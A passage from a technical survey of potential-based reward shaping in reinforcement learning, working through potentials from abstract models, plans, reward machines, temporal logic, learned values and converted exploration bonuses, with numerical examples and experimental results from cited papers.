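| Potentials of A, B and C | 0.81, 0.90, 1 | 0.35, 0.59, 1 |
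| A step that stays in A | −0.081 | −0.035 |
| The step from A into B | 0 | +0.18 |
| Crossing A in five steps, discounted total | −0.28 | 0 |

With matched time scales, the agent's net reward for crossing the room is zero if it takes five steps, positive if it is faster and negative if it is slower. The step through the door now carries a clear positive reward. Because potentials are equivalent to initial values, the mismatched potentials start the agent with value estimates that are far too high, which it has to correct by visiting the states.

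Real rooms differ in size, so one abstract discount factor rarely fits them all. The model can instead discount by 0.9 per step and let each move to the next room succeed with some probability, with the agent staying where it is if the move fails. A probability of 0.16 corresponds to a room of five steps, and larger rooms get lower probabilities. With 0.16, A, B and C have the values 0.23, 0.39 and 0.66, which are the true values at the entrance of each room.

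In *Realizable Abstractions*, Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) prove that an abstract model that never underestimates what the agent can achieve can have a lower discount factor than the original model only if the agent has to spend several steps in each group and rewards are rare. If the agent can pass through any group in a single step, the two discount factors must be equal.

Even a well-chosen discount factor does not help if a group's states differ too much. In one of their examples, with γ = 0.95, the agent can enter a room either 11 or 21 steps from the exit. Discounting reduces a reward at the exit to 0.57 of its value from the nearer entrance and to 0.34 from the farther one, so no single number describes the room well. Their models can record which group the agent came from, which helps when the entrances lead from different rooms. If both lead from the same room, the developer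 has to group the states differently. A potential that used this record would depend on the previous room, so the state would have to include that room.

### Errors in the model

A group can also include states on both sides of a barrier. In *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control*, Jewett and Saisubramanian (2025) trained agents that move smoothly through an arena, using grid puzzles as abstract models. A door fills a whole cell in the grid but only part of that cell in the arena, so positions in front of a locked door and behind it fell into the same group. The planner could not distinguish between them and proposed impossible moves. A potential with one value per group would likewise give the agent no reward for getting past the door. Jewett and Saisubramanian corrected the model by assigning the space on each side of the door to the neighbouring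 cell.

The experiments also compared a model that kept all the grid cells with one that merged connected empty cells into rooms. The room model worked well in a task where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, because picking up the key and passing the door both change the abstract state. But in a U-shaped maze and in an arena with strips of lava, the whole floor was one room, so the potential hardly changed before the agent reached the goal, and the agents did poorly.

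The full method also gives the agent the next cell to go to. An agent given only the grid potentials matched the full method in the U-shaped maze and came close in the key task, both of which have fixed layouts, but it struggled when hazards and objects were in new places every episode.

A wrong connection in the model need not prevent the agent from finding the right policy, because the potential is still a function of the state. In 2023 experiments, Cipollone and colleagues added a false passage to the model from one of the eight rooms straight to the goal, and then a second false passage into that room. Each error slowed learning, but the agent still found the right policy, and sooner than without any potential.

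*The Mechanism Matters* (2026) takes simplification further by describing a potential from a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as which door leads to a goal. Distance is measured in links of this graph instead of cells, so the potential can indicate that a door matters without revealing where the goal is. With the graph, 29 of 30 training runs solved the task, compared with 21 without it. With a corrupted graph, the agent did about as well as without any graph (0.375 against 0.387). The program also sets the potential to zero at time limits, which distorts the last step if the learner bootstraps.

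A model that omits a danger has a different effect, because the potential can then reward the agent for moving toward the danger. If a map shows lava as ordinary floor, the shortest path may run straight across it, and the potential rises along the way. The optimal policy still avoids the lava because the task reward makes it a bad choice, but the agent has to discover this by dying, perhaps many times, which in a simulator only makes training longer.

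Even a correct map does not remove this problem, because terminal states must have zero potential. If all other potentials are negative, as when the potential is minus the distance to the goal, stepping into lava raises the potential to zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that halfway to the goal, with a straight-line potential, this step earns a shaping reward of about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. Telescoping cancels the difference over the whole episode, but an agent at the start of training has only the rewards for single steps to guide it.

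Jewett and Saisubramanian's algorithm applies the formula to the last step in the same way as to every other step. This is harmless at the goal, because the remaining distance is zero. At lava, the terminal condition holds only if the model assigns lava a value of zero. A strongly negative value would keep the agent away from lava, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Values from earlier tasks

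Without a map or a model, an agent may still be able to estimate the potential from tasks it has already solved. The values it learned in one task apply only to that task's states, so a value for "third cell from the left" in one building can't be used in another. *Autonomous Shaping* (Konidaris and Barto, 2006) instead attaches values to sensor readings that mean the same thing in every task. For example, a robot that searches several buildings for a heat source can learn that a high temperature reading goes with a high value, even though the floor plans have nothing in common.

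After each task, the program fits a function L that predicts the learned values of states from their sensor readings. In a new task, L supplies the initial values of unseen states, which is equivalent to using L as a potential. L is an ordinary potential only if it stays fixed during the new task. If the program instead uses L to compute a shaping reward, it must also set the potential of the goal to zero, even though the sensor signal may be strongest there.

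*Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features* (Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto, 2012) reports the experiments in more detail. The agent moves and turns a rod among obstacles until its tip touches a target. Each action gives a reward of −1, and reaching the target gives 1000. Five beacons emit signals that weaken with distance, and one of them is always at the target, but the agent is not told which. It was trained on areas of 10 by 10 or 15 by 15 units and then tested on one of 40 by 40, where the best solution takes 69 steps.

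Without practice, the agent needed more than 100,000 steps to reach the target for the first time. After one practice task it needed at most a little over 70,000 steps, and after six it needed between 20,000 and 40,000. When three beacons surrounded the target instead, a single practice task reduced the number of steps to at most about 25,000. However, practice did not shorten the time the agent took to learn a near-optimal policy. L overestimated the value of many states, and the agent had to unlearn those estimates.

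The method depends on the signal meaning the same thing in the test as it did in training. Konidaris and colleagues trained agents with a beacon at the target, then moved the beacon partly towards a random point for the test. The learned values still helped as long as the target had more influence on the beacon's position than chance did. When the beacon's position was completely random, an agent could take nearly four times as long to find its first solution as one with no prior training. In the other cases, the agents recovered after the first episode and within a few more were ahead of those that had started from scratch. Konidaris and Barto (2005) had earlier warned that an unfortunate set of practice tasks could leave an agent worse off than no practice at all.

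## Potentials derived from plans, automata and temporal logic

Much of what developers know about a task is qualitative. They may know that the agent needs a key before it can open the door, or that it has to bring both the coffee and the mail. A program can turn such knowledge into a numerical potential by measuring how much of the task the agent has completed.

### Numbering the steps of a plan

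Grześ and Daniel Kudenko introduced plan-based shaping in 2008. The developer describes the task in STRIPS, a planning language that defines each action by its preconditions and effects. In the test task, the agent moves through a maze with five rooms, two halls and six flags. The episode ends when the agent reaches the exit, where it receives a reward of 100 for each flag it has collected. The STRIPS description has two actions. MOVE takes the agent to a neighbouring area if there is a door, and TAKE picks up a flag in the agent's current area.

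From this description, a standard planner finds a sequence of 17 actions that collects all six flags. The plan passes through 18 situations, each defined by the agent's area and the flags it holds. The program numbers them from 0 to 17 and sets

Φ(s) = w × step(s),

where step(s) is the number of the situation that matches state s, and w is a scaling factor (here 600/18, or about 33). The agent enters room C twice, at step 2 with no flags and at step 7 with three, and the flags tell the program which step applies. With γ = 0.99, moving from step 5 to step 6 earns 0.99 × 200 − 166.7 = 31.3, and each move that stays at step 5 costs 1.7.

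Seven areas and 64 combinations of flags make 448 possible situations, so most of them are not on the plan. If these all had potential 0, leaving the plan at step 6 would incur a penalty of 200. An agent whose plan relied on a door that does not exist might then never leave the room, because every real exit would incur this penalty. Grześ gives an off-plan situation the potential of the last plan step the agent reached, which reduces the penalty for leaving at step 6 to 2. The agent may reach the same situation from different steps, so the program keeps the highest potential assigned to it so far. These values can rise during training, and the potential becomes a fixed function of the state only when they stop rising.

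Grześ ran each method ten times, training agents with Sarsa for 10,000 episodes per run with all Q-values starting at zero. Without shaping, every agent learned to pick up one flag and go straight to the exit. Only agents with plan-based potentials learned to collect all six flags, though not in every run.

A potential from value iteration over all 448 situations did notably worse, although it used the same facts about the maze. It rises along many routes to the goal, whereas the plan's potential rises along only one. In the first 50 episodes of one run, the agent entered 202 different situations with the value-iteration potential and 106 with the plan. Grześ thinks the agent spread its experience over too many long routes and so settled on short ones with few flags. The remedy Grześ suggests is to extract the best path from the model and number its steps as in a plan.

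### Subgoals named by a person

A person can also name the subgoals directly, without a planner. The simplest version ignores their order. In one of Grześ's comparisons, the potential is 100 times the number of flags the agent holds. This encourages the agent to go to the nearest remaining flag each time, which often makes the whole route longer than necessary. In the maze, agents with this potential settled on a suboptimal route even when they started with optimistic values and explored widely.

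If the developer knows the order of the subgoals, the program can number them like the steps of a plan. Developers often know only part of the order, for example that both keys come before the door. Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023) handle this case in *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning* by counting completed subgoals and enforcing only the order the developer specified.

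### Reward machines

A single reward machine can represent several acceptable orders of events. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. A detector reports events such as "the agent is at the coffee station". After each action, the machine changes state according to these events and outputs the task reward.

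In one task, an agent has to bring coffee and mail to an office without stepping on any decorations. Apart from its terminal states, the machine has four states: nothing fetched, only coffee, only mail, and both. Reaching the office without both items has no effect. Reaching it with both ends the episode with a reward of 1, and stepping on a decoration ends it with a reward of 0.

The program obtains potentials by running value iteration on the machine as if the agent could cause any event in a single step. With γ = 0.9, the value is 1 with both items, 0.9 with one and 0.81 with none. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these values v* and set Φ = −v*, with Φ = 0 in the terminal states. Values from an abstract model would normally be used as the potential with a positive sign. The table gives the reward, including the task reward, for each kind of step under both sign conventions.

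| Step | Φ = −v* | Φ = +v* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens, no items yet | +0.081 | −0.081 |
| The agent fetches the first item | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing happens, one item | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| The agent fetches the second item | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing happens, both items | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| The agent delivers both items | 2 | 0 |
| The agent breaks a decoration, no items yet | +0.81 | −0.81 |

For example, under the paper's convention, an uneventful step with no items earns 0.9 × (−0.81) + 0.81 = 0.081, and fetching the first item earns 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.81 = 0, so the agent earns more on the uneventful step. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that the negative sign encourages progress because waiting earns more in later states. But the higher reward only makes up for the delay in reaching those states. Waiting forever with no items is worth 0.081/(1 − 0.9) = 0.81, and fetching an item at once and then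 waiting forever is worth the same, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

They also point out that breaking a decoration earns a positive shaping reward when the potential is negative, just as stepping into lava did with a negative distance potential, but brings a penalty when the potential is positive.

The sign does not change the best policy, but it does affect early learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that the first update raises an action's value only if the reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the initial value. If all values start at zero, the negative sign raises the value of waiting and leaves the value of fetching unchanged.

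However, Toro Icarte and colleagues initialized their Q-tables at 2. By Wiewiora's equivalence, adding −v* is the same as initializing them between 1 and 1.19. True values in this task cannot exceed 1, so the agent has less overestimation to correct. This may be why shaping helped ordinary Q-learning in their grid worlds. Shaping also helped a variant that reuses each experience for every state of the machine, but not a hierarchical method that learns a separate policy for each of its transitions.

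In a continuous environment where neural networks learned to touch moving balls in a given order, shaping lowered every method's performance when one network had to learn all ten tasks. This may be because networks usually start with values near zero, where the negative sign favours waiting, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

With either sign, the potential changes only when the agent completes an errand, so it doesn't guide the agent to the coffee station. As in the room models, the discount factor has to match the time scale. If each errand takes about ten steps, the machine's discount factor should be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. With the positive sign, fetching the first item then earns about +0.19 instead of 0.

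### From a formula to a potential

Developers can also write the task as a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Toro Icarte and colleagues credit Camacho and colleagues (2019) with arguing that a program can translate such languages into reward machines, and with the shaping method described above.

Take the simpler task of bringing only coffee to the office without breaking a decoration. Let c mean "at the coffee station", o "at the office" and d "on a decoration". The formula is

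¬d U (c ∧ (¬d U o)),

where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and U means "until". In words, the agent must avoid decorations until it reaches the coffee, and from then on avoid them until it reaches the office.

The program builds the automaton by working out what remains of the formula after each step. The rule for "A until B" is that B fulfils it immediately. Otherwise A must hold now, and the whole requirement carries over to the next step. Here this gives four states:

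- At the start, the whole formula remains. Coffee reduces it to ¬d U o, a decoration makes it false, and anything else leaves it as it is.
- With coffee, ¬d U o remains. The office makes it true, and a decoration makes it false.
- "True" and "false" are the two terminal states, success and failure.

A simple potential is the share of required events completed so far, which is 0 at the start and 0.5 once the agent has the coffee. Both terminal states, delivery and a broken decoration, have potential 0. With γ = 0.9 and a task reward of 1 for success, the agent receives 0.45 for fetching the coffee and −0.05 for each further step while carrying it. It receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for delivering the coffee and −0.5 for breaking a decoration on the way.

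A finite machine cannot count without bound, so the method cannot express a reward that depends on how many times the agent has visited a place, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note.

A developer may also use a formula only as advice and take the task reward from elsewhere. Müller and Kudenko list user-written formulas and automatically extracted automata among the sources of potentials.

### What the agent has to observe

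In these methods, the potential depends on how far the agent has progressed through the task, which may not be clear from its location. The state in the theorem is then the pair (s, u), where s is the state of the environment and u is the state of the machine. If the agent cannot observe u, shaping still preserves the ranking of policies by total return, but it no longer subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in what looks to the agent like a single state.

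Suppose an agent observes only which cell it is in, and it is in a passage with the coffee and mail to the left and the office to the right. It has mostly gone left when carrying nothing and right when carrying both items. With Φ = +v*, shaping lowers the average return it records for going left by about 0.81 and for going right by about 1. This can change which action has the higher estimated return.

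This agent would struggle even without shaping, because the right direction depends on what it has already fetched. Toro Icarte and colleagues solve both problems by adding u to the agent's input. Any standard algorithm can then learn over the pairs and keep its convergence guarantee. In the two-errand task, this multiplies the number of non-terminal states by up to four. The same applies to plans and lists of subgoals whenever the environment does not record which steps the agent has completed.

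### Faulty plans in the flag maze

Grześ tested four kinds of error, each with two initial Q-values. The table gives the results with plan-based potentials. Agents in the first column started with Q-values of 0 and trained for 10,000 episodes. Those in the second started with Q-values of 600, the highest possible reward, lost 1 for every move and trained for 100,000 episodes.

| Error in the plan | Values start at 0 | Values start at 600 |
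|---|---|---|
| It misses a shortcut | Better than the plan | Better than the plan |
| It uses a door that does not exist | All six flags in 7 of 10 cases | Learned less smoothly than with a correct plan |
| It omits a flag | Did not recover the missing flag | Found it, but more slowly than by counting flags |
| It takes the flags in a poor order | Had trouble even following the plan | Settled on a suboptimal route |

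The shortcut is easy to discover because it takes the agent directly from step 6 of the plan to step 9, which raises the potential by three steps at once. The flag that the plan omits is harder to learn to collect, because picking it up brings no shaping reward and the agent has to discover its value at the exit.

The poor order hurt performance most because, after collecting its second flag, the agent was much closer to the last flag and the exit than to the third flag on the plan. Adding the number of flags to the potential helped, but with values starting at 0, performance still only came close to the best that the faulty plan allowed.

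In theory, Sarsa should keep improving in all these cases if training continues forever. But the agents' share of random moves fell from 30 to 1 per cent during training, and the maze also rewards partial success, giving 500 to an agent that leaves with five flags. An agent can therefore settle on a mediocre policy before it finds a better one.

### Long plans with errors

Müller and colleagues tested faulty plans in tasks that give a reward only for complete success. They first found a problem with long plans, even correct ones: the shaping reward shrinks with each step. If the potential rises by c per step and γ = 0.99, the shaping reward for advancing from step k to k + 1 is c(0.99 − 0.01k). This is 0.99c for the first step, 0.49c for the fifty-first and zero for the hundredth.

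The penalty for unproductive moves is also larger at later steps. After moving from step 1 to step 2, the agent can make 67 such moves before the total penalty exceeds the bonus for advancing, but after moving from step 10 to step 11 it can make only eight. An agent that needs more moves than that to find the next subgoal may learn to avoid the later part of the plan.

Their alternative is a potential that grows exponentially,

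Φ(s) = R × b^(step(s) − n),

where R is the reward for reaching the goal, n the length of the plan and b a constant greater than 1/γ. Terminal states have potential 0. Advancing now earns (γb − 1)Φ(s) and waiting costs (1 − γ)Φ(s), so their ratio is the same at every step. With b = 32, the value in the main experiments, the agent can make 343 unproductive moves after each subgoal.

The agents used tabular Q-learning, with ten runs of 500,000 steps per method. For comparison, Müller and colleagues ran the hierarchical method from *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity* (2022), which extracts subgoals from inaccurate symbolic models and learns separate policies for reaching them.

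- In a small platform game, the plan omitted a hidden key and a one-way tube. It sent the agent down a ladder that breaks after one use, which would have left it stuck. All methods coped with this, including Q-learning without a plan.
- In a household task, the plan did not specify which key opens which door. Q-learning alone solved the task reliably in only 40 per cent of runs. Agents with either potential solved it reliably by the end of training, and those with the exponential potential learned faster.
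- With ten useless steps added to the start of the household plan, agents with the linear potential never succeeded in an evaluation. The exponential potential gave the best results of all the methods.
- In a crafting task, the plan called for four pieces of wood at the start, although the agent can carry only one. With the exponential potential, all ten agents solved the task reliably after 150,000 steps. With the linear potential, one agent solved it unreliably at the very end. The hierarchical method and Q-learning alone never succeeded.

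The hierarchical method needs at least one workable order of subgoals in the plan, while a potential leaves every action available, so the agent can skip a step it cannot carry out. The exploration schedule may also explain part of the difference from Grześ's results, since Müller and colleagues reduced random moves only after an agent had reached the goal.

The agents in these results stored their values in tables. With b = 32 and a plan of ten steps, the potential at the first subgoal is only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ times the goal reward. A table can use such a small difference, but a neural network's errors would probably be larger than it. A smaller b might work nearly as well, because Müller and colleagues found little difference between values of b above 1/γ. When b was at or below 1/γ, agents never solved the household task.

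*Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that plans written by language models often stopped short of the goal and were ineffective for shaping.

*Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* also uses an approximate plan but gives a weaker guarantee. It preserves only the agent's long-term behaviour, which allows a wider choice of shaping rewards. The paper applies this approach to simulated robots that handle objects.

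When several agents learn together, plans that are sound individually can conflict, for instance if two agents set out for the same flag. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin (2013) builds potentials from such plans. The shaping preserves the equilibria but can change which one the agents learn.

### When the specification is the task reward

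The errors in these plans affected only the guidance. In Grześ's maze, the sixth flag was worth 100 at the exit even when the plan omitted it, so an agent that explored enough could still discover its value.

A reward machine can supply both the potential and the task reward, in which case an error in the machine can change which policy is optimal. If the developer forgets the condition about decorations and the shortest way to the office leads across them, the optimal policy is to walk over them. Potential-based shaping preserves this optimal policy, and further training brings the agent closer to it.

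The effect of errors in the event detector also depends on whether the detector controls only the potential or the task reward as well. Müller and colleagues do not require an accurate detector, because the agent can learn from the task reward which steps of the plan are useful. But if the detector also controls the task reward and classifies an empty cup as coffee, the agent receives the full reward for delivering empty cups, and a learning curve based on that reward would not show the error.

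## Potentials that change while the agent learns

Most plan- and model-based methods fix their potentials before training starts. An exception is Grześ's flag maze, where the values of situations outside the plan could rise during training. Many automated methods estimate the whole potential from the agent's experience, so they revise it continually. Changing the potential can break the guarantee, as in the example of the doorway whose potential dropped after the first visit.

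Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that a small change to the formula prevents this. The shaping reward for a move from s to s′ at step t becomes

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s),

where Φₜ is the version of the potential in force at step t. The program reads each potential while the agent occupies the state. Over a path of n steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ₁(s₁) − Φ₀(s₀)] + γ[γΦ₂(s₂) − Φ₁(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦₙ(sₙ) − Φₙ₋₁(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦₙ(sₙ) − Φ₀(s₀).

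Both terms for s₁ use version 1 of the potential, and the two terms for each other intermediate state also share a version, so the sum telescopes however much the potential changes between steps. As Bahrpeyma notes, a single bound must hold for all versions, and terminal states still need a potential of zero.

The theorem does not require the revisions to be sensible. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, point out that Devlin and Kudenko worked mainly with randomly generated potentials, which did not improve performance. (The theorem covers potentials over states. A later method that learned advice about actions as a changing potential turned out not to preserve the best policy.)

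### Matching the versions

Suppose an agent can go from S to the goal directly or through A and B. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and S and the goal have potential 0. A and B start with potential 1 because they are unexplored, and each drops to 0.4 when the agent arrives. A program that follows the theorem uses 0.4 both when the agent arrives at one of these states and when it leaves. A program that computes both terms from the potentials at the start of each move adds a discounted potential of 1 on arrival but subtracts only 0.4 on departure.

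| Move | Matched versions | Mismatched versions |
|---|---|---|
| S to A | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0 = 0.36 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.90 |
| A to B | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.04 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.4 = 0.50 |
| B to goal | 0 − 0.4 = −0.40 | 0 − 0.4 = −0.40 |
| Discounted total | 0 | 1.026 |

The residue of 1.026 is the sum of the two drops of 0.6, discounted by 0.9 and 0.81. Without shaping, the detour is worth 0.81 and the direct move is worth 1. The residue raises the detour's value to about 1.84, so the agent does better by taking it. The residue disappears once the potential stops changing.

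The same mistake can occur when a developer fades out a fixed potential by multiplying the shaping reward by a shrinking weight w. As Bahrpeyma explains, the weight has to be part of the potential, which makes the shaping reward γwₜ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₜΦ(s). If the weight changes only between episodes and terminal states have potential zero, the two versions give the same rewards.

Correct matching preserves the ranking of policies, but the agent's estimates can still be temporarily misleading. Suppose action a ends the episode with a reward of 1 and action b ends it with 0.8. The agent tries action a when its current state has potential 0.5, and records 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The potential then falls to 0, and the agent tries action b and records 0.8. It now prefers b, and a purely greedy agent would never try action a again. A fixed potential would have lowered both estimates by the same amount. Because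 a changing potential can shift them by different amounts, no choice of initial Q-values is equivalent to it, which Devlin and Kudenko also proved.

### Values learned on a coarser grid

Grześ and Kudenko (2010), in *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning*, use a simplified version of the task, as in the room models, but the program learns its values during training instead of solving a model beforehand. The main learner is Sarsa on a fine grid of states. A second learner keeps one value V(z) for each cell z of a coarser grid. When the agent leaves z for another cell z′ after t steps, the program updates

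V(z) ← (1 − α)V(z) + α[r + γᵗV(z′)],

and the main learner receives γV(z′) − V(z) as its shaping reward. Because the update discounts by the number of steps the agent actually took, the coarse values are on the same time scale as the fine ones.

The coarse grid speeds up learning because values spread back from the goal through fewer cells. If the thirty cells before the goal in the corridor form six groups of five, the goal's value reaches the start after six successful episodes instead of thirty. However, all coarse values are zero until the agent receives its first reward, so the method does not help the agent find that reward sooner.

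Grześ and Kudenko tested it on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The agent received 1 for reaching the top of the right-hand hill and −1 for the left-hand one. The benefit grew with the number of states:

| States in the fine grid | Episodes | Total reward, Sarsa alone | Total reward with coarse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
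| 1,600 | 20,000 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 10,000 | about 47,000 | 1,500 | about 7,200 |

The published algorithm does not match the versions exactly. It updates V(z) just before computing the shaping reward, so the reward subtracts the new value when the agent leaves a cell, although it added the old value when the agent entered. With a learning rate of 0.1 the difference is small, and it vanishes as the values settle. The algorithm also applies the formula to the final move without setting the final state's potential to zero. This matters if the coarse cell that contains the goal also contains ordinary states, since its value is then usually positive.

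### Optimistic potentials for R-max

Grześ and Kudenko's second method is for R-max, an algorithm that learns a model and treats unknown actions as the best possible. An action counts as known in a state once the agent has tried it there m times. R-max then computes a new plan from the observed outcomes. Its guarantee of near-optimal behaviour still holds with shaping if the potential is never lower than the true optimal value.

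To obtain such a potential, the program builds a second model in which actions always have their intended effect and there are no walls. Solving this model by value iteration gives values at least as high as the true ones. As the agent bumps into walls, the program adds the agent's observations to the model and solves it again, which brings the potential closer to the true values.

A few unlucky outcomes can make the model too pessimistic, such as when the agent slips sideways the first two times it tries an action. The program therefore waits until R-max has gone 100 episodes without learning a new action. It then adds imaginary successes to every action tried fewer than m times, bringing each count up to m, and solves the model again. If the old potential was too low, the new one makes the agent explore again.

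In a maze where actions failed 20 per cent of the time, R-max learned most slowly without shaping. It learned about as fast with the potential from the initial wall-free model as with a handmade one based on straight-line distance, and fastest with the revised potential. All versions reached the same final performance. The method requires the developer to know where the goal is and what each action is supposed to do.

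Changing the potential causes less trouble in R-max than in Sarsa. After each change, R-max recomputes all its values from the model with the new potential, so no estimates based on an older potential remain.

### Potentials from good and bad episodes

A potential can also come from comparing successful episodes with unsuccessful ones. Chen, Schomaker and Cruz (2024), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Continuous Robotic Reaching Tasks*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target. Their program keeps the 2,000 best episodes so far, ranked by total reward, and calls the top half good and the bottom half bad. After each episode, it draws equal numbers of both and counts how often each position of the arm's tip, rounded to 10 centimetres, occurs in them. The potential of a position is

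(N_good − N_bad) / (N_good + N_bad).

A position that occurs six times in good episodes and twice in bad ones has a potential of 0.5. A neural network learns to predict these potentials, so it can also assign them to positions the arm has never visited.

The arm learned with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous movements. With the potential, 2 of 20 training runs failed, and without it, 6 of 20 failed. If the methods were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would occur in about a quarter of such comparisons. The average reward over training was clearly higher with the potential. A trained network also guided a real arm to the target in five steps.

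The potential stays fixed within each episode, so both potential values in the shaping formula come from the same version. But Chen and colleagues leave the discount factor out of the formula, although the agent discounts by 0.99. Since the potential lies between about −1 and 1, this omission changes the reward by roughly 0.01 per step at most, which is small compared with the task penalty of at least 0.5 for each step away from the target.

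A more serious risk is that the potential reflects what the agent has done so far. If all the early successes took a roundabout route, positions along that route receive high potentials, while those along a shorter, untried route do not. Chen and colleagues warn that using the potential too early could trap the agent in a mediocre solution, and they rely on random exploration to prevent this.

### The agent's own value estimate as the potential

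The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which the agent is already estimating. Adamczyk and colleagues use this estimate to define the potential Φ(s) = η maxₐ Q(s, a), where η is a constant that the developer chooses.

If learning converges, the agent's final value for a state, V, must equal the optimal value V∗ minus the potential ηV. Solving for V gives V = V∗/(1 + η), so the final potential is η/(1 + η) times V∗. With η = 2, the potential is two thirds of V∗, the ideal potential.

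The potential contains no information that the agent did not already have. Its effect is easiest to see in a learner that estimates only state values. The error that drives each update is

r + γηV(s′) − ηV(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) = (1 + η)[r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − V(s)].

With η = 2, this shaping is the same as tripling the learning rate and dividing all rewards by three. In a learner with Q-values, it also lowers the values of actions that the agent considers inferior. The final values of states shrink to a third, but the differences between the values of actions stay the same.

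Adamczyk and colleagues prove convergence for learners that store their values in a table, if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). For γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. The proof does not cover the settings that produced gains in their experiments on 40 Atari games. Those experiments used neural networks and the same γ, with values of η from 0.5 to 10, and a value of about 2 worked best overall.

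Shaping raised the median score across the games from 45 to 60 per cent of human level. With the best of six values of η for each game, scores improved by more than 10 per cent in 21 games and more than doubled in 5 of these, but shaping still hurt performance in 6. The values were chosen after the runs, which favours the shaped agents.

A potential based on the agent's own estimates can also feed errors in those estimates back into the reward. Bahrpeyma suggests computing the potential from the target network, an older copy of the agent's network that changes more slowly. Adamczyk and colleagues expected this to be more stable too, but found that the current network worked much better.

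### Converting exploration bonuses

Developers often reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states, for example with a bonus that shrinks each time the agent returns to the same state. These bonuses are not differences of potentials, and they can change which policy is best. An agent that earns a bonus for unpredictable observations may stay in front of a screen showing random images and ignore its task.

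Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, convert such bonuses into a safe form. The agent receives each bonus until the last step of the episode, when the program deducts all of them, adjusted for discounting. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a three-step episode leads to a deduction of 1/0.81, or about 1.23, on the third step. Discounted back to the first step, this deduction equals 1 and cancels the bonus.

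At any point in the episode, the bonuses still to come cancel with their share of the final deduction. This leaves only the deduction for past bonuses, which the next action cannot change. The cancellation requires that the episode ends and that no bonus depends on actions the agent takes after receiving it. Most exploration bonuses meet the second condition, but a bonus for states from which the agent can influence many outcomes does not, because its size partly depends on later actions.

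The large deduction can lead the agent to treat states near the end of an episode as bad, even if the goal is there. A normalised version subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the expected deduction is zero. Forbes and colleagues compared the versions in a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The table gives the number of training steps until the agent reached the goal reliably, with its average episode length afterwards in brackets.

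| Reward | Bonus seldom changes the best policy | Bonus often changes the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95 million (35.9) | Did not converge |
| Unconverted bonus | 1.46 million (37.3) | 6.07 million (62.0) |
| Converted bonus | 2.29 million (37.1) | Did not converge |
| Converted and normalised | 1.67 million (36.4) | 1.26 million (51.2) |

Converting the bonus to potential-based form slowed learning slightly where the bonus was mostly harmless. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in easy tasks the agent learns too early that the bonuses bring no net reward, and so stops exploring.

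*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) introduces generalized reward matching, which lets the program deduct each bonus earlier, as long as the agent has already received it. For instance, the program can deduct a bonus one step after giving it. Generalized reward matching can express every potential-based shaping reward that preserves the optimum.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested these conversions in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent rarely scores without an exploration bonus. The bonus came from random network distillation, in which one network is trained to predict the output of another, fixed network. The agent receives the prediction error as a bonus, which is largest in unfamiliar states.

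The agent never scored when the bonuses were deducted at the end of the episode. The adjustment for discounting grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the deduction is about 23,000 times the discounted sum of the bonuses. Deducting each bonus after one step avoided this growth, but the agents still scored less than those with the unconverted bonus. A third method, which reduces the bonus to zero over the first half of training, did well at first, but its scores fell sharply as the bonus approached zero and did not recover.

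The paper's method, ADOPS, corrects a bonus only when that bonus would change which actions are best. It estimates future task reward and future bonuses separately. Suppose the current policy would yield 1 in task reward and 0.5 in bonuses, while another action would yield 0.9 in each. The action is worse at the task but has a higher total, 1.8 compared with 1.5, so ADOPS reduces its bonus by slightly more than 0.3 to bring its total below the policy's. If an action is at least as good as the policy in task reward but has a lower total because of bonuses, ADOPS raises its bonus.

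ADOPS does not require episodes to end, and it allows bonuses that depend on later actions. However, its proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that does not settle on a policy that changing a single action would clearly improve. Early in training the estimates are poor, so Forbes and colleagues also tried a variant that phases the corrections in gradually. This variant scored highest and was the only one of three to beat the unconverted bonus by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038, with 20 runs each). That is modest evidence, given that they tested three variants. The advantage over the earlier conversions was much clearer.

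### Replay buffers

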